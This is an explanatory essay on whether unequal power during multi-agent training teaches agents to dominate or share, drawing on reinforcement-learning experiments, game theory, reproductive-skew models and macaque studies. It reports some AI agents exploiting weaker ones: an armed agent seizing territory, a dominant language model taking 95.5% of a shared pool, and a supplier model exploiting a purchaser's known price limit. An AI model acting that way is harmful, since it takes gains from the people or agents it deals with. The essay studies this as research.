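# How the power structure of a training environment shapes the social norms agents learn

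## What the question means and the terms it needs

Artificial agents that learn together pick up social habits, such as sharing, yielding, punishing and taking. Which habits benefit them depends partly on who can make whom worse off. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied a small case, a computer game called Gathering. Two agents move about a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits put the other player out of the game for a set time, during which the shooter has the apples to itself. Hitting the other player earns no points. Both players begin by acting more or less at random and, over 40 million steps, settle on whatever has earned them points. They learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for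 a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

In Gathering, both players have the same weapon. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave it to only one of twelve players. Their orchard was larger, and a patch stripped bare stayed bare until the game restarted. The armed player learned to keep the others out of a territory and to harvest it slowly enough for the apples to keep growing back. It collected more than the other players, who generally stripped the rest of the map.

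That result could mean two things. Training may have produced an agent disposed to take from weaker agents, which would keep doing so in other games and with other partners, or it may have produced an agent that uses a beam when it has one.

The hypothesis is that agents with nearly equal power learn to share and show restraint, while under unequal power the strong learn to dominate and the weak learn to submit. Part of this is almost obvious, since an agent that learns only from reward will tend to use any advantage that brings reward. The harder question is what agents retain from training once the advantage is gone or their partners have changed. In Gathering, two players with equal beams still learned to shoot each other when apples were scarce, which counts against the simple version of the hypothesis.

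### Millidge's conditions

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more careful version in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was asking whether anything like human values could survive in a world of many competing AI systems, given the common worry that competition strips away every value except the drive for resources. His answer was that kindness, affection and anger at cheats came out of competition in the first place, because a group that cooperates beats individuals who fight one another. But they come out of it only under certain conditions, and he listed six:

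- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can overrule any one of them.
- Interactions are positive-sum, meaning that the parties can gain from dealing with each other.
- Agents can cheat and deceive, and so have to guard against it. If nobody could cheat, much of what people call values would have no work to do.
- Agents remember past dealings and have reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
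- Their computing power is limited, so they rely on rules of thumb like "thou shalt not steal" instead of calculating each time whether a theft would pay.

Millidge's version treats equal power as one ingredient among several, so the shooting in Gathering does not refute it. Players in Gathering cannot talk, and each chooses its action from what is currently on its screen, so a player cannot treat a rival differently because of an earlier attack. An experiment that equalises power but leaves out memory and communication tests the simple hypothesis but is barely a test of Millidge's.

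He also distinguished being "more powerful than anybody" from being more powerful than everybody. An agent that could beat any single rival still has to reckon with the rivals joining forces, unless it could beat all of them together. The power structure of a group therefore includes what coalitions can do. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance" for a group whose rank and file jointly hold down would-be rulers.

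Millidge argued from evolution and game theory and reported no experiment. One commenter on the talk objected that the goodness he described arose among humans of similar power, and that how humans have treated other species is not encouraging. This is a serious objection to optimism about AI, and the treatment of other species is also what the equal-power condition predicts.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

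Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent towards actions that led to more reward. The players in Gathering use a method called Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the agent keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the reward still to come, and after each step the algorithm corrects it:

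$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new situation, and *a′* any action available there, while α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the new evidence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This affects aggression because knocking out a rival brings no immediate reward, only uncontested apples later. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher γ, the more patient ones, attacked more readily. In practice a neural network computes the estimates, and learning changes the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output.

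Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together, each on its own reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that when one agent changes its strategy, the best strategy for the others changes too, yet researchers typically train each agent without regard to how its actions will affect what the others learn. Leibo and colleagues used this approach, called naive multi-agent training, in which each player treated the other as part of the environment. This matters for norms because a naive learner shoots back only if doing so has tended to bring in apples, and cannot do it in order to teach its attacker to stop. Some later methods, beginning with LOLA in 2018, let an agent take account of how its opponent will learn.

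Self-play is the special case in which a program trains against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo did. The copies are equally skilled, but one can have more power than another if the game's rules give only one player a beam.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Leibo and colleagues put numbers on the same structure, with the first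 player's score first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's score from 3 to 4 against a cooperator and from 0 to 1 against a defector, so it is the better move whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

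Game theorists label the four scores R (reward for mutual cooperation, 3), T (temptation, 4), S (the sucker's payoff, 0) and P (punishment for mutual defection, 1). A game of this kind is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one of two motives to defect. These motives are greed (T > R) and fear (P > S), and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

No single action in Gathering counts as defection, so Leibo and colleagues had to identify the social dilemmas from players' scores. They treated players trained where apples were plentiful as cooperators and players trained where apples were scarce as defectors, matched them in every combination and averaged the scores. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed meant the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples, and fear meant the danger of being removed.

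An unequal outcome is not by itself evidence of unequal power, because equal players in a prisoner's dilemma can end up with unequal payoffs. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled two players who meet repeatedly and learn about each other by the same rule. Depending on where the players started, they ended in mutual cooperation, mutual defection or a stable state in which one exploited the other.

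### Power, norms, exploitation and dispositions

Power is the ability to change another agent's outcome without its consent. The beam gives an agent power by force. An agent can also have power by controlling a resource, such as the only patch that still bears fruit. Move order alone can give an agent power, because whoever draws first from a shared pool decides what is left for the rest.

Information can also be a source of power. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a bargaining experiment between a supplier and a purchaser in which the supplier knows progressively more. At first it has only a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry. Then it knows for certain that the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier. Finally, it also knows the most the purchaser can pay. When the supplier knew this maximum, it exploited the purchaser. Moderate information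 asymmetry could instead lead to market failure.

One form of power is the ability to leave. An agent's outside option is what it would get by leaving the group or refusing the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which either player may decline to play, and both then receive a payoff between P and R. If that payoff is 2 in the table above, the best reply to a defector is to decline and take 2 instead of 1, and a defector hoping for 4 also gets 2.

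Having less power is different from being worse off, and experiments on "asymmetry" often mix the two. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, call a dilemma asymmetric whenever the agents' payoffs differ. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner's previous conviction adds five years to any sentence he gets. He is worse off in every outcome, but each prisoner can add exactly two years to the other's sentence by confessing, so their power is equal. In another of their games, two agents collect coins, and one earns three times as much per coin as the other. When the poorer agent takes a coin of the richer one's colour, the richer one loses 3 points. The poorer agent loses only 1 point in the reverse case, so it has more power to do harm.

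A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group mostly follow and that others tend to punish them for breaking. Peace among players in an orchard with plenty of fruit is not enough to establish a norm, since they may be leaving each other alone only because they have nothing to fight over. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) sets a stricter test, requiring a shared judgement of what is acceptable that third parties uphold by punishing wrongs. She holds that other primates have no such norms, so on her definition, evidence from monkeys and apes concerns the precursors of norms at best.

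Exploitation means taking a gain that a partner cannot prevent and that leaves the partner worse off than available cooperation would. The condition that the partner cannot prevent it has borderline cases. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes foraging agents that learned to trade food. One of the traders also learned to leave some food out for a third agent, which took it and left the traders alone. The paper likens this to what researchers on food sharing call tolerated theft, in which an owner gives up food because defending it would mean losing more. The owner could in principle prevent such a loss, but the more it would lose by resisting, the closer the arrangement comes to exploitation.

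A disposition is a tendency that persists when the partner, the task or the agent's own power changes. A role effect is a change in a finished model's behaviour caused by the position it is given, with its weights untouched. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied groups of four language models sharing a common pool. The groups divided the pool almost equally when all members had the same standing, and less equally when one was dominant. This general fall in equality is a role effect. In the most unequal version, GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of the remaining pool as the dominant member, while OpenAI's o3 took 20.5%. Since both held the same position, this gap comes from differences between the models. These figures alone don't establish whether it would persist across tasks and partners, as a disposition must.

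### Four processes that "learning" can cover

People say that macaques, villages, neural networks and chatbots all "learn" to share or to dominate. The word covers four processes, and each body of evidence is mainly about one or two of them.

| Process | What changes | How long it lasts | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic evolution | How common certain genes are in a population | Many generations | Comparisons between primate species |
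| Cultural transmission | What individuals copy from and teach one another | As long as members pass it on | Human societies; primate groups whose membership or power balance changed |
| Weight training | The numerical settings of a network | Until further training alters them | Small learning agents; language models trained in competition |
| Adjustment within one conversation | Only the text the model is working from | Until that text is gone | Language models placed in unequal roles |

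Agents can learn in different ways in the same kind of game. The armed player in the orchard acquired its territory over thousands of games, each of which slightly changed its weights. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) presents a similar orchard to language models through written instructions, with five agents, a beam that makes its target lose twelve steps and then walk back, and apples whose value depends on their colour. The values are hidden, so a model has to learn them as it eats, which it can do without any change to its weights.

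The rows also overlap. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) summarises, later generations of language-model agents could inherit the successful strategies of earlier ones. This is cultural transmission among machines. Populations of Claude kept cooperating at around 80 to 90%, while populations of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined.

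A finding about one process can suggest a guess about another but can't confirm it. If despotic and tolerant macaque species differ in their genes, that is evidence about selection over very long periods, but it is little evidence about what a few million training steps do to a network. A human group can keep a norm of sharing after the balance of power has shifted, because parents and elders go on teaching it. A small network has no elders to do this, so if training continues and sharing is no longer rewarded, the same learning rule that produced the habit can overwrite it. A commenter on Millidge's talk made a similar point about people, saying that a child who learns to ask its parents for lifts grows up and drops the habit almost as soon as it stops being useful.

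Language models bring a further complication because they learn a great deal from human text about how people behave, including bosses and kings, before any training in competition. If such a model grabs the pool when told it is in charge, it may be drawing on that text, so the behaviour is not evidence that unequal power during training taught it to do so. To show that, an experimenter would have to vary the power structure while training is updating the model's weights, then test the finished agent with new partners and in new positions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) lists whether the effects of different training schemes persist after further training or on unfamiliar tasks among the questions that "remain largely unanswered".

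## Why unequal power changes which norms pay

If a strong agent cares only about its own reward, it will share with a weak one only when taking everything would leave it worse off than sharing. The weak agent can make this so by threatening to retaliate, leave or find allies. Game theorists and biologists have worked out how effective each threat is, and unequal power weakens each in a different way.

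### Retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defection pays. If the same two players keep meeting, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did before. The harshest way to do this is a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Keep the earlier scores of R = 3 and P = 1, but raise the temptation T to 5. Let δ, the discount factor, be the probability that another round follows. (It can equally stand for how much a player cares about later rounds, as γ did in Q-learning.) A player who always cooperates with Grim earns R every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once and P from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

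$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With these scores, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A betrayal gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so an average of one further round is enough to deter it.

Now suppose one player is hard to hurt, perhaps because it has a private supply of whatever the two produce together, and still gets 2.8 points a round when its partner retaliates. A betrayal still gains it 2 points, but it then loses only 0.2 points a round. The losses take ten rounds to cancel the gain, and the threshold rises to about 0.91.

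| Strong player's score per round under retaliation | Loss in each later round | Further rounds needed, on average | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | none | no number is enough | none |

The weak player's threshold is still 0.5, so it would cooperate forever if δ were 0.8. Cooperation would fail anyway, because it needs both players and the strong player would defect.

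In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) proved that, in a wide class of games where players contribute to a common fund, full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if every player meets this condition. Grim then sustains it, so a cleverer strategy would not help where Grim fails. In these games, the worst the others can do to a player is to stop contributing. A partner with a beam or allies might be able to lower the strong player's score further.

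Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) vary inequality continuously in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up *c* to help its partner. A strong player's help is worth (1 + α)*b* to the partner and a weak player's only (1 − α)*b*, where α is 0 for equals and approaches 1 as inequality grows. The strong player has less to gain from cooperating because it receives the weak player's help. Reciprocity is stable only if the probability of meeting again exceeds *c*/[(1 − α)*b*], the formula above applied to the strong player. With *c* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, that probability must exceed 0.4 for equals and 0.8 at α = 0.5. Once α reaches 0.6, no probability is high enough.

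When cooperation fails in a prisoner's dilemma, the weak player does best to defect as well. Both then lose, the weak one usually by more, but the strong player has nobody left to exploit. The snowdrift game, which Colnaghi and colleagues also studied, works differently. Two people are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to do the digging but would sooner dig alone than stay stuck. Here a two-faced rule can spread: cooperate with equals and with stronger partners, and defect on weaker ones. ("Cooperate" in these models means tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.)

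With the same numbers and α = 0.5, a weak player who digs alone gets 0.7 instead of the 1.1 it would get if both dug, while the strong player gets 0.5 instead of 0.1. The weak player stops digging after that first round, but it would have earned nothing by refusing from the start. If the chance of meeting again is below 0.8, the strong player gains more from that one round than from a long partnership in which both dig. This fits the definition of exploitation. It depends on the task as well as the gap in power, since Colnaghi and colleagues found that exploitative rules almost never spread in the prisoner's dilemma.

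Punishment can also be one-sided. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* describes an evolutionary model in which powerful individuals can punish others more easily and escape punishment themselves. When power was very unequal, a powerful and selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic. When power was more equal, the society became more egalitarian. A high rate of cooperation in a group is therefore poor evidence that its strongest members cooperate.

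### Leaving

Biologists call the uneven division of breeding within a group reproductive skew. Vehrencamp's founding model, *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), assumes that dominant animals can increase their share of the breeding until their subordinates would do better outside the group. In 1993 Reeve and Ratnieks named the smallest share a dominant must concede to keep a subordinate in the group the "staying incentive". They added a "peace incentive", the share it must concede to stop the subordinate from fighting it to the death.

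Reeve, Emlen and Keller (1998), in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, set out the calculation for a pair. Count the offspring of a dominant breeding alone as 1. A subordinate breeding alone would produce *x*, and the two together produce *k*. Their genetic relatedness is *r*, which is 0 for strangers and 0.5 for full siblings. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours whichever option gives the larger sum of an animal's own offspring and its partner's, with the partner's multiplied by *r*. A subordinate that stays for a share *p* of the group's offspring gets *pk* of its own, and its partner has the remaining (1 − *p*)*k*. If it leaves, it has *x* and its partner has 1. The smallest share that keeps it in the group makes the two options equal:

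$$pk + r(1-p)k = x + r \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{x - r(k-1)}{k(1-r)}$$

For unrelated animals this reduces to *x/k*, the subordinate's outside option divided by the group's output. If a subordinate could raise 0.4 alone and the pair raise 2 together, the dominant has to leave it 20% of the output. If the subordinate cannot breed elsewhere, the dominant can leave it nothing.

The subordinate in this example ends up with 0.4, the same as it would have had alone, and the dominant ends up with 1.6, so the dominant gets the whole benefit of living together. Becoming more useful does not help the subordinate. If its work raised the pair's output to 3, it would still get 0.4, which would be only 13% of the total. Relatives settle for even less because they also gain from the dominant's offspring. A full sibling with the same prospects would stay for no share. When *x* is greater than *k* −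 1, the dominant cannot profitably offer enough, and the subordinate leaves.

All this assumes that the dominant decides the division. Summers, in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, reviews models in which the dominant can only evict. The subordinate can then increase its own share until the dominant would be better off alone, which in the example happens when the subordinate takes 50%. So for the same pair with the same outside options, the subordinate's share could be anywhere between 20% and 50%, depending on who controls the division. The split also changes when dominants compete. In Reeve's "bidding game", several dominants want the same helper, and a helper that adds more to a group gets a larger share.

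Reeve and colleagues also modelled the case in which neither animal controls the division and both spend part of the group's resources on a tug-of-war over it. If the animals are unrelated, the model predicts that they waste half of the group's resources this way, however unequal they are. A subordinate that fights only a quarter as efficiently as the dominant still gets a third of what is left. In this model the outside option does not directly affect the shares, although the subordinate will still leave if it gets too little.

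The evidence somewhat favours the version in which dominants make concessions. That version predicts more unequal breeding among closer relatives, whereas the tug-of-war predicts little effect or the reverse. In all eleven comparisons that Reeve and colleagues made among cooperatively breeding birds, breeding was more unequal in the groups of closer relatives. However, some of these comparisons were between parents with their offspring and unrelated animals, where both models predict the same result, so Reeve and colleagues did not rule out the tug-of-war. For artificial agents with separate rewards, *r* is zero, and the effect of being able to leave is the part of the theory that still applies. A designer who builds a training environment with no way to leave sets *x* to zero, perhaps unintentionally.

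### Joining forces

Vehrencamp assumed that a subordinate can escape exploitation only by leaving. Subordinates who can act together have another option, and how well this works depends on how their individual strengths combine.

Suppose one agent has strength 10 and its rivals have strength 1 each. If strength simply adds, ten rivals can match it and eleven can beat it. The engineer Frederick Lanchester, writing about air and land warfare during the First World War, worked out a different rule for fights in which everyone can fire at once. Each side then loses members at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If the sides have *A* and *B* members with individual strengths *a* and *b*,

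$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

and the quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight. The side with the larger product of strength and *squared* number wins, which is why this is known as the square law. The lone agent scores 10 × 1² = 10. Three rivals score 9 and lose, and four score 16 and win. Against an agent of strength 100, eleven rivals would be enough, compared with 101 if strength merely added.

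Lanchester's equations describe large forces that wear each other down, so "four" is only a rough guide for a handful of agents. But ganging up does have the advantage that the square law describes, because each extra ally adds to the attack and also draws fire away from the others. If the allies have to fight one at a time, as in a narrow passage, they lose that advantage and their strengths only add up. Summers discusses Bingham's theory that thrown weapons let people punish bullies at little risk to themselves. This theory relies on the same effect, because many people can throw at one target. In a computer game, the designer determines which rule applies by choosing whether several players can hit the same target together.

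In a group with nine others of strength 1, the agent of strength 10 is stronger than any other member under either rule. If strength adds, it is also stronger than the other nine combined, who total 9. Under the square law, the nine together score 81, and any four of them could defeat it. Millidge's condition that a coalition can overrule any single agent therefore holds under the square law but fails if strength adds, even though the group's members are identical in both cases.

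Allies also have to be willing to step in, and anyone who protects a victim takes a risk while bystanders share the benefit without taking one. Gavrilets modeled this problem in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012). In his model, group members differ in fighting ability, and the stronger take resources from the weaker and have more offspring as a result. He showed that everyone else in the group gains when someone stops such a transfer, because each success makes the bully a more dangerous competitor to them all. A tendency to side with victims can therefore evolve out of self-interest, but only if coalitions are highly effective against bullies. Coalitions are that effective under the square law, but mostly not when their members' strengths simply add up.

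Most great apes form coalitions and yet remain hierarchical, as Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) point out in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, so having allies is not enough to produce equality. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, suggest that the missing ingredient is gossip. Individuals in their model want to dominate others, resent being dominated, and have no altruistic feelings. As their capacity for language grew, they could turn private resentment into alliances against whoever was on top. The change from hierarchy to equality came suddenly, with the whole population acting as one dominant coalition. If this is right, agents that cannot communicate during training might develop no egalitarian norms, however closely matched they are, and a modest improvement in communication might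 then produce those norms all at once. The model is too simple to give a precise threshold for this change.

### From volunteers to subjects

It is hard to explain how despotism starts if weak agents can leave or join forces. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) uses a simulation to explain how it could develop from small groups without leaders.

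The simulated population lives on 50 patches of land. The individuals on each patch either accept a leader or do without one, and try to produce a surplus, for instance by digging an irrigation system. Larger groups find it harder to coordinate, and leaders help. In one set of runs, a group of 20 has about a 14% chance of producing the surplus without a leader and an 82% chance with one. The leader keeps a fraction of the surplus and turns it into extra offspring, and the rest lets the group grow. Children inherit their parents' habits with occasional mutations, including how much they keep as leaders and how much they let a leader keep before their offspring move away.

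In Powers and Lehmann's model, followers accepted leaders without coercion because getting part of a surplus often was worth more than keeping all of it rarely. How much leaders kept depended on the penalty for leaving. When there was none, followers evolved to leave greedy leaders, and leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When one migrant in five died on the way, followers tolerated greedier leaders, and leaders kept more. This is the logic of the staying incentive, and Powers and Lehmann present their model as an extension of skew theory.

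They added population growth, which the formula for a pair leaves out. The surplus made groups with leaders grow, in one run from about 40 members to 80, and the larger population crowded out anyone on the same patch who tried to live without a leader. Hierarchy lasted when the surplus allowed a lot of growth, but appeared and then collapsed when it allowed only a little. Followers had been right to accept a leader, but the growth that followed made leaving a worse option. Whether the leader is then exploiting them depends on which alternative one compares their situation with. They may be better off than their leaderless ancestors and still much worse off than under a leader who had to compete to keep them.

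Followers in this simulation can leave but cannot act together. The paper represents the possibility of organised resistance with a single number, the largest reproductive advantage a leader can gain from the surplus, and notes that it should be smaller where followers form coalitions. Leaders kept more when this maximum was higher. The model therefore supports the claim about exits much better than any claim about the combined effect of exits and coalitions.

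Selfish leaders can also be useful to the group they bully. *The altruistic side of aggressive greed* (2014) reports mathematical models of conflict between groups, in which high-ranking individuals take what they want from their group-mates but also make the contribution on which success against other groups depends. They have the most reason to fight because they keep most of the winnings. This makes it harder to infer an agent's disposition from its behaviour, because the same greed can lead it to exploit its group-mates and to fight other groups on their behalf.

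### When inequality helps

The results so far suggest that more equal agents cooperate better, but Hauser and colleagues showed that this is true only when the agents are alike in other respects.

In their main game, each of *n* players receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to pay into a common fund. The game multiplies each player's payment by that player's productivity, a number between 1 and *n*, and divides the total equally. With two players who both have a productivity of 1.6, each unit paid in returns 0.8 to the person who paid it and gives 0.8 to the other, so paying in costs 0.2 per unit. By defecting, the richer player saves 0.2 on each unit of its own endowment, but loses 0.8 on each unit of the poorer player's endowment once the poorer player stops paying. Cooperation can last only if the richer player has at most 4δ times as much as the poorer one, which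 is twice as much if δ is 0.5. Hauser and colleagues proved that every game in their class has a degree of inequality beyond which cooperation is impossible.

If one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3, the more productive player loses only 0.05 per unit it contributes, because most of the money comes back to it, while the other loses 0.35. With equal endowments, the less productive player is the one tempted to defect, and cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.37. Giving the more productive player about 2.2 times the other's endowment lowers this to 0.17, the minimum possible, where both players need the same δ. Unequal endowments help here because they even out an existing difference in the players' temptation to defect.

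Hauser and colleagues then tested this on people paired online for at least 20 rounds. In one treatment, the more productive player also had the larger endowment, and pairs earned more than in any other treatment. In another, the less productive player had the larger endowment, and cooperation quickly broke down. The two groups seemed to follow different norms. In the first, most of the richer players gave the same fraction of their endowment as their partner did, even when this meant giving three times as much. In the second, the richer player often gave only the same amount as their partner.

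A follow-up paper, *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the result is less favourable to weaker players. It compares the division of endowments that sustains cooperation under the worst conditions with the division that produces the most total wealth. Both favour productive players, but the second is always more unequal. In one three-player example, simulated learners earned the most when the endowments were 65%, 35% and nothing. The player with nothing still received a third of the fund because the rules guaranteed it. But it had no payment to withhold, so if the other two could have changed the rules, it would have been in the position of a subordinate who cannot leave. A group can therefore have high total output while one member depends entirely on the others' goodwill or on someone to enforce the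 rules.

### What a learner would find

None of this requires an agent to do algebra. In the simulations by Hauser and colleagues, players started with random strategies. At each step one of them compared its current strategy with a randomly chosen alternative, while the others' strategies stayed fixed, and switched with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\tilde{\pi} - \pi)}}$$

where π is the payoff of the old strategy, π̃ that of the new one, and *s* sets how strongly the difference counts. Cooperation tended to evolve where the equations allow it, and never when one player had almost all of the endowment. Grim itself did badly, because players in the simulation made occasional mistakes and Grim never forgives one. A more forgiving strategy took its place. It repeats full payment after any round in which everyone gave the same fraction, including a round in which everyone gave nothing.

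These players are much simpler than neural networks, but like agents in naive multi-agent training, each follows its own payoff and treats the others as fixed. Reward-driven training should therefore tend towards the same outcomes, though it may not reach the cooperative ones. Colnaghi and colleagues found that universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable at every level of inequality, however likely the players are to meet again, so a population that starts out defecting can keep defecting even when everyone would get a higher payoff from cooperation.

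There is also reason to expect agents learning by trial and error to discover exploitation before its remedies. A strong agent can learn from one lucky grab that taking is rewarded. It learns that a subordinate will leave when offered less than 20% only if subordinates sometimes do leave during training. Coalitions are even harder to discover by accident. If it takes four agents to bring down a bully, and each attacks at random one time in ten, all four will attack together about once in ten thousand tries, and the attackers will learn from every smaller attack that resistance is a mistake. This calculation describes an idealised case, and learners that communicate or copy one another could do much better.

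A learner can find an incentive to exploit others without acquiring a disposition to do so. Summers makes a similar point about human history. Despotism increased enormously over the last 10,000 years, but he sees no need to suppose that people's inherited propensities changed. The same propensities could have led to more despotism as circumstances changed.

An agent's conduct during training may not show which norm it has learned. In Colnaghi and colleagues' variable-power model, each individual carries a rule that specifies whether to reciprocate or defect when paired with an equal, a stronger partner or a weaker one, which gives eight possible rules. Four of them defect on the weak, including one that defects on everybody and one that reciprocates with everybody else. An agent that holds the strong position throughout its training earns exactly the same reward under all four, so the reward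 cannot favour one over another. The four rules produce different behaviour only when the agent meets an equal or somebody stronger.

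## Despotic and tolerant primate species compared

Macaques are the closest natural equivalent to a controlled comparison of power structures, because most of the roughly 25 species live in groups with the same make-up. These groups have several adult males, which left their birth group when they matured, and several females, which stay with their mothers and sisters. In some species the victim of an attack usually flees, while in others it often hits back, and the two may be grooming each other a few minutes later. If unequal power leads to domination and submission, the species with the steepest hierarchies should also reconcile, share and cooperate least. They do reconcile least, but most of the evidence on sharing and cooperation points in the opposite direction.

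### Measuring power and norms in a group of monkeys

In *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques*, Duboscq, Micheletta and colleagues (2013) watched 36 adult females in two wild groups on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi for 2,480 hours and applied the usual measures to them.

Steepness measures how much animals differ in their ability to win contests. Researchers score each animal by its wins and losses against every opponent, order the animals by rank and take the slope of their scores. A steepness of 0 means rank makes no difference to who wins, and 1 is the maximum possible difference. Directional consistency measures how one-sided aggression is. If A attacks B nine times and B attacks A once, the index is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Researchers also count how often the victim of an attack retaliates. Female crested macaques retaliated in a median of 27% of aggressive encounters, and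 they rarely bit each other.

These numbers depend heavily on which encounters are counted. In one of the two groups, directional consistency was 0.98 for fights with a clear winner but 0.62 for all aggression started by females. More than half of aggressive encounters had no clear winner, and the first figure excludes them. Leaving out these fights, which the subordinate did not lose, can make a hierarchy look strict.

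Two animals that groom after a fight might have groomed anyway. To measure reconciliation, Duboscq and colleagues therefore watched opponents for up to ten minutes after a fight and compared this with another occasion when the same two were near each other and had not been fighting. They called a pair "attracted" if friendly contact came sooner after the fight and "dispersed" if it came sooner on the other occasion. The conciliatory tendency is the share of attracted pairs minus the share of dispersed ones. It was 41% in one group (45% − 4%) and 47% in the other (51% − 4%).

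Grooming patterns show how widely friendly relations extend. Both groups scored about 0.85 on a scale from 0, where a female concentrates her grooming on very few others, to 1, where she spreads it evenly over all of them. To measure sharing, researchers usually put out food and count how many animals get to eat.

All these measures describe patterns of behaviour, but a norm also involves punishment for breaking it. None of them records whether other group members punish an animal that refuses to reconcile or keeps the food for itself.

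### Four grades and two explanations

The primatologist Bernard Thierry sorted macaque species into four grades, from most despotic to most tolerant. *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades* (Silvere, Lamy and colleagues, 2026) lists the 18 traits the scheme is now based on, including the severity of aggression, favouritism towards kin and how evenly a group divides resources. The reconciliation rates below come from a survey in *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* (Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk, 2009).

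| Grade | Example | Conciliatory tendency (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most despotic) | Rhesus macaque | 7% |
| 2 | Long-tailed macaque | 18% |
| 3 | Barbary macaque | 20% |
| 4 (most tolerant) | Tonkean macaque | 50% |

The same facial expression can mean different things at different points on the scale. A rhesus macaque that silently bares its teeth is formally submitting. Female crested macaques, which belong to grade 4, made the same face mostly in friendly encounters, and as often to lower-ranking animals as to higher-ranking ones. Species in the middle of the scale don't always fit the pattern. Pigtailed macaques count as despotic, yet their reconciliation rate of about 32% is higher than that of Barbary macaques.

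The primatologist Carel van Schaik explained such differences with the socioecological model, in which the power structure depends on control of a resource, here food. If food comes in clumps that one animal can defend, an animal gains food by winning fights. Rank then decides who eats, relatives gain by backing one another, and a steep hierarchy of families forms. If food is too scattered to defend, animals gain little by fighting and the hierarchy stays shallow. Predators also matter, because an animal that cannot safely live alone has little choice but to stay in its group.

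The model has had a mixed record. *Reflections on connections*, a primatologist's essay on the field, notes that data have contradicted many predictions of models of this kind. Duboscq and colleagues report that social style among macaques seems unrelated to environment, while closely related species tend to resemble each other. Thierry's explanation is that the traits are linked, so a change in one restricts what the others can be. For example, if attacks are dangerous, it is risky to hit back or to approach the attacker afterwards to make up.

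*What isn't social tolerance?*, by DeTroy, Haun and van Leeuwen, points out that the two explanations also define tolerance differently. Most researchers who use Thierry's grades use tolerance to mean equality. In van Schaik's model, a dominant animal is tolerant when it gives up food or matings it could have taken, and it does so because it needs its subordinates' support. Tolerance should therefore be greatest between equality and extreme despotism, since animals without a hierarchy have no privileges to give up and extreme despots have no reason to give theirs up. This resembles the staying incentive, except that subordinates bargain with their support rather than the threat to leave.

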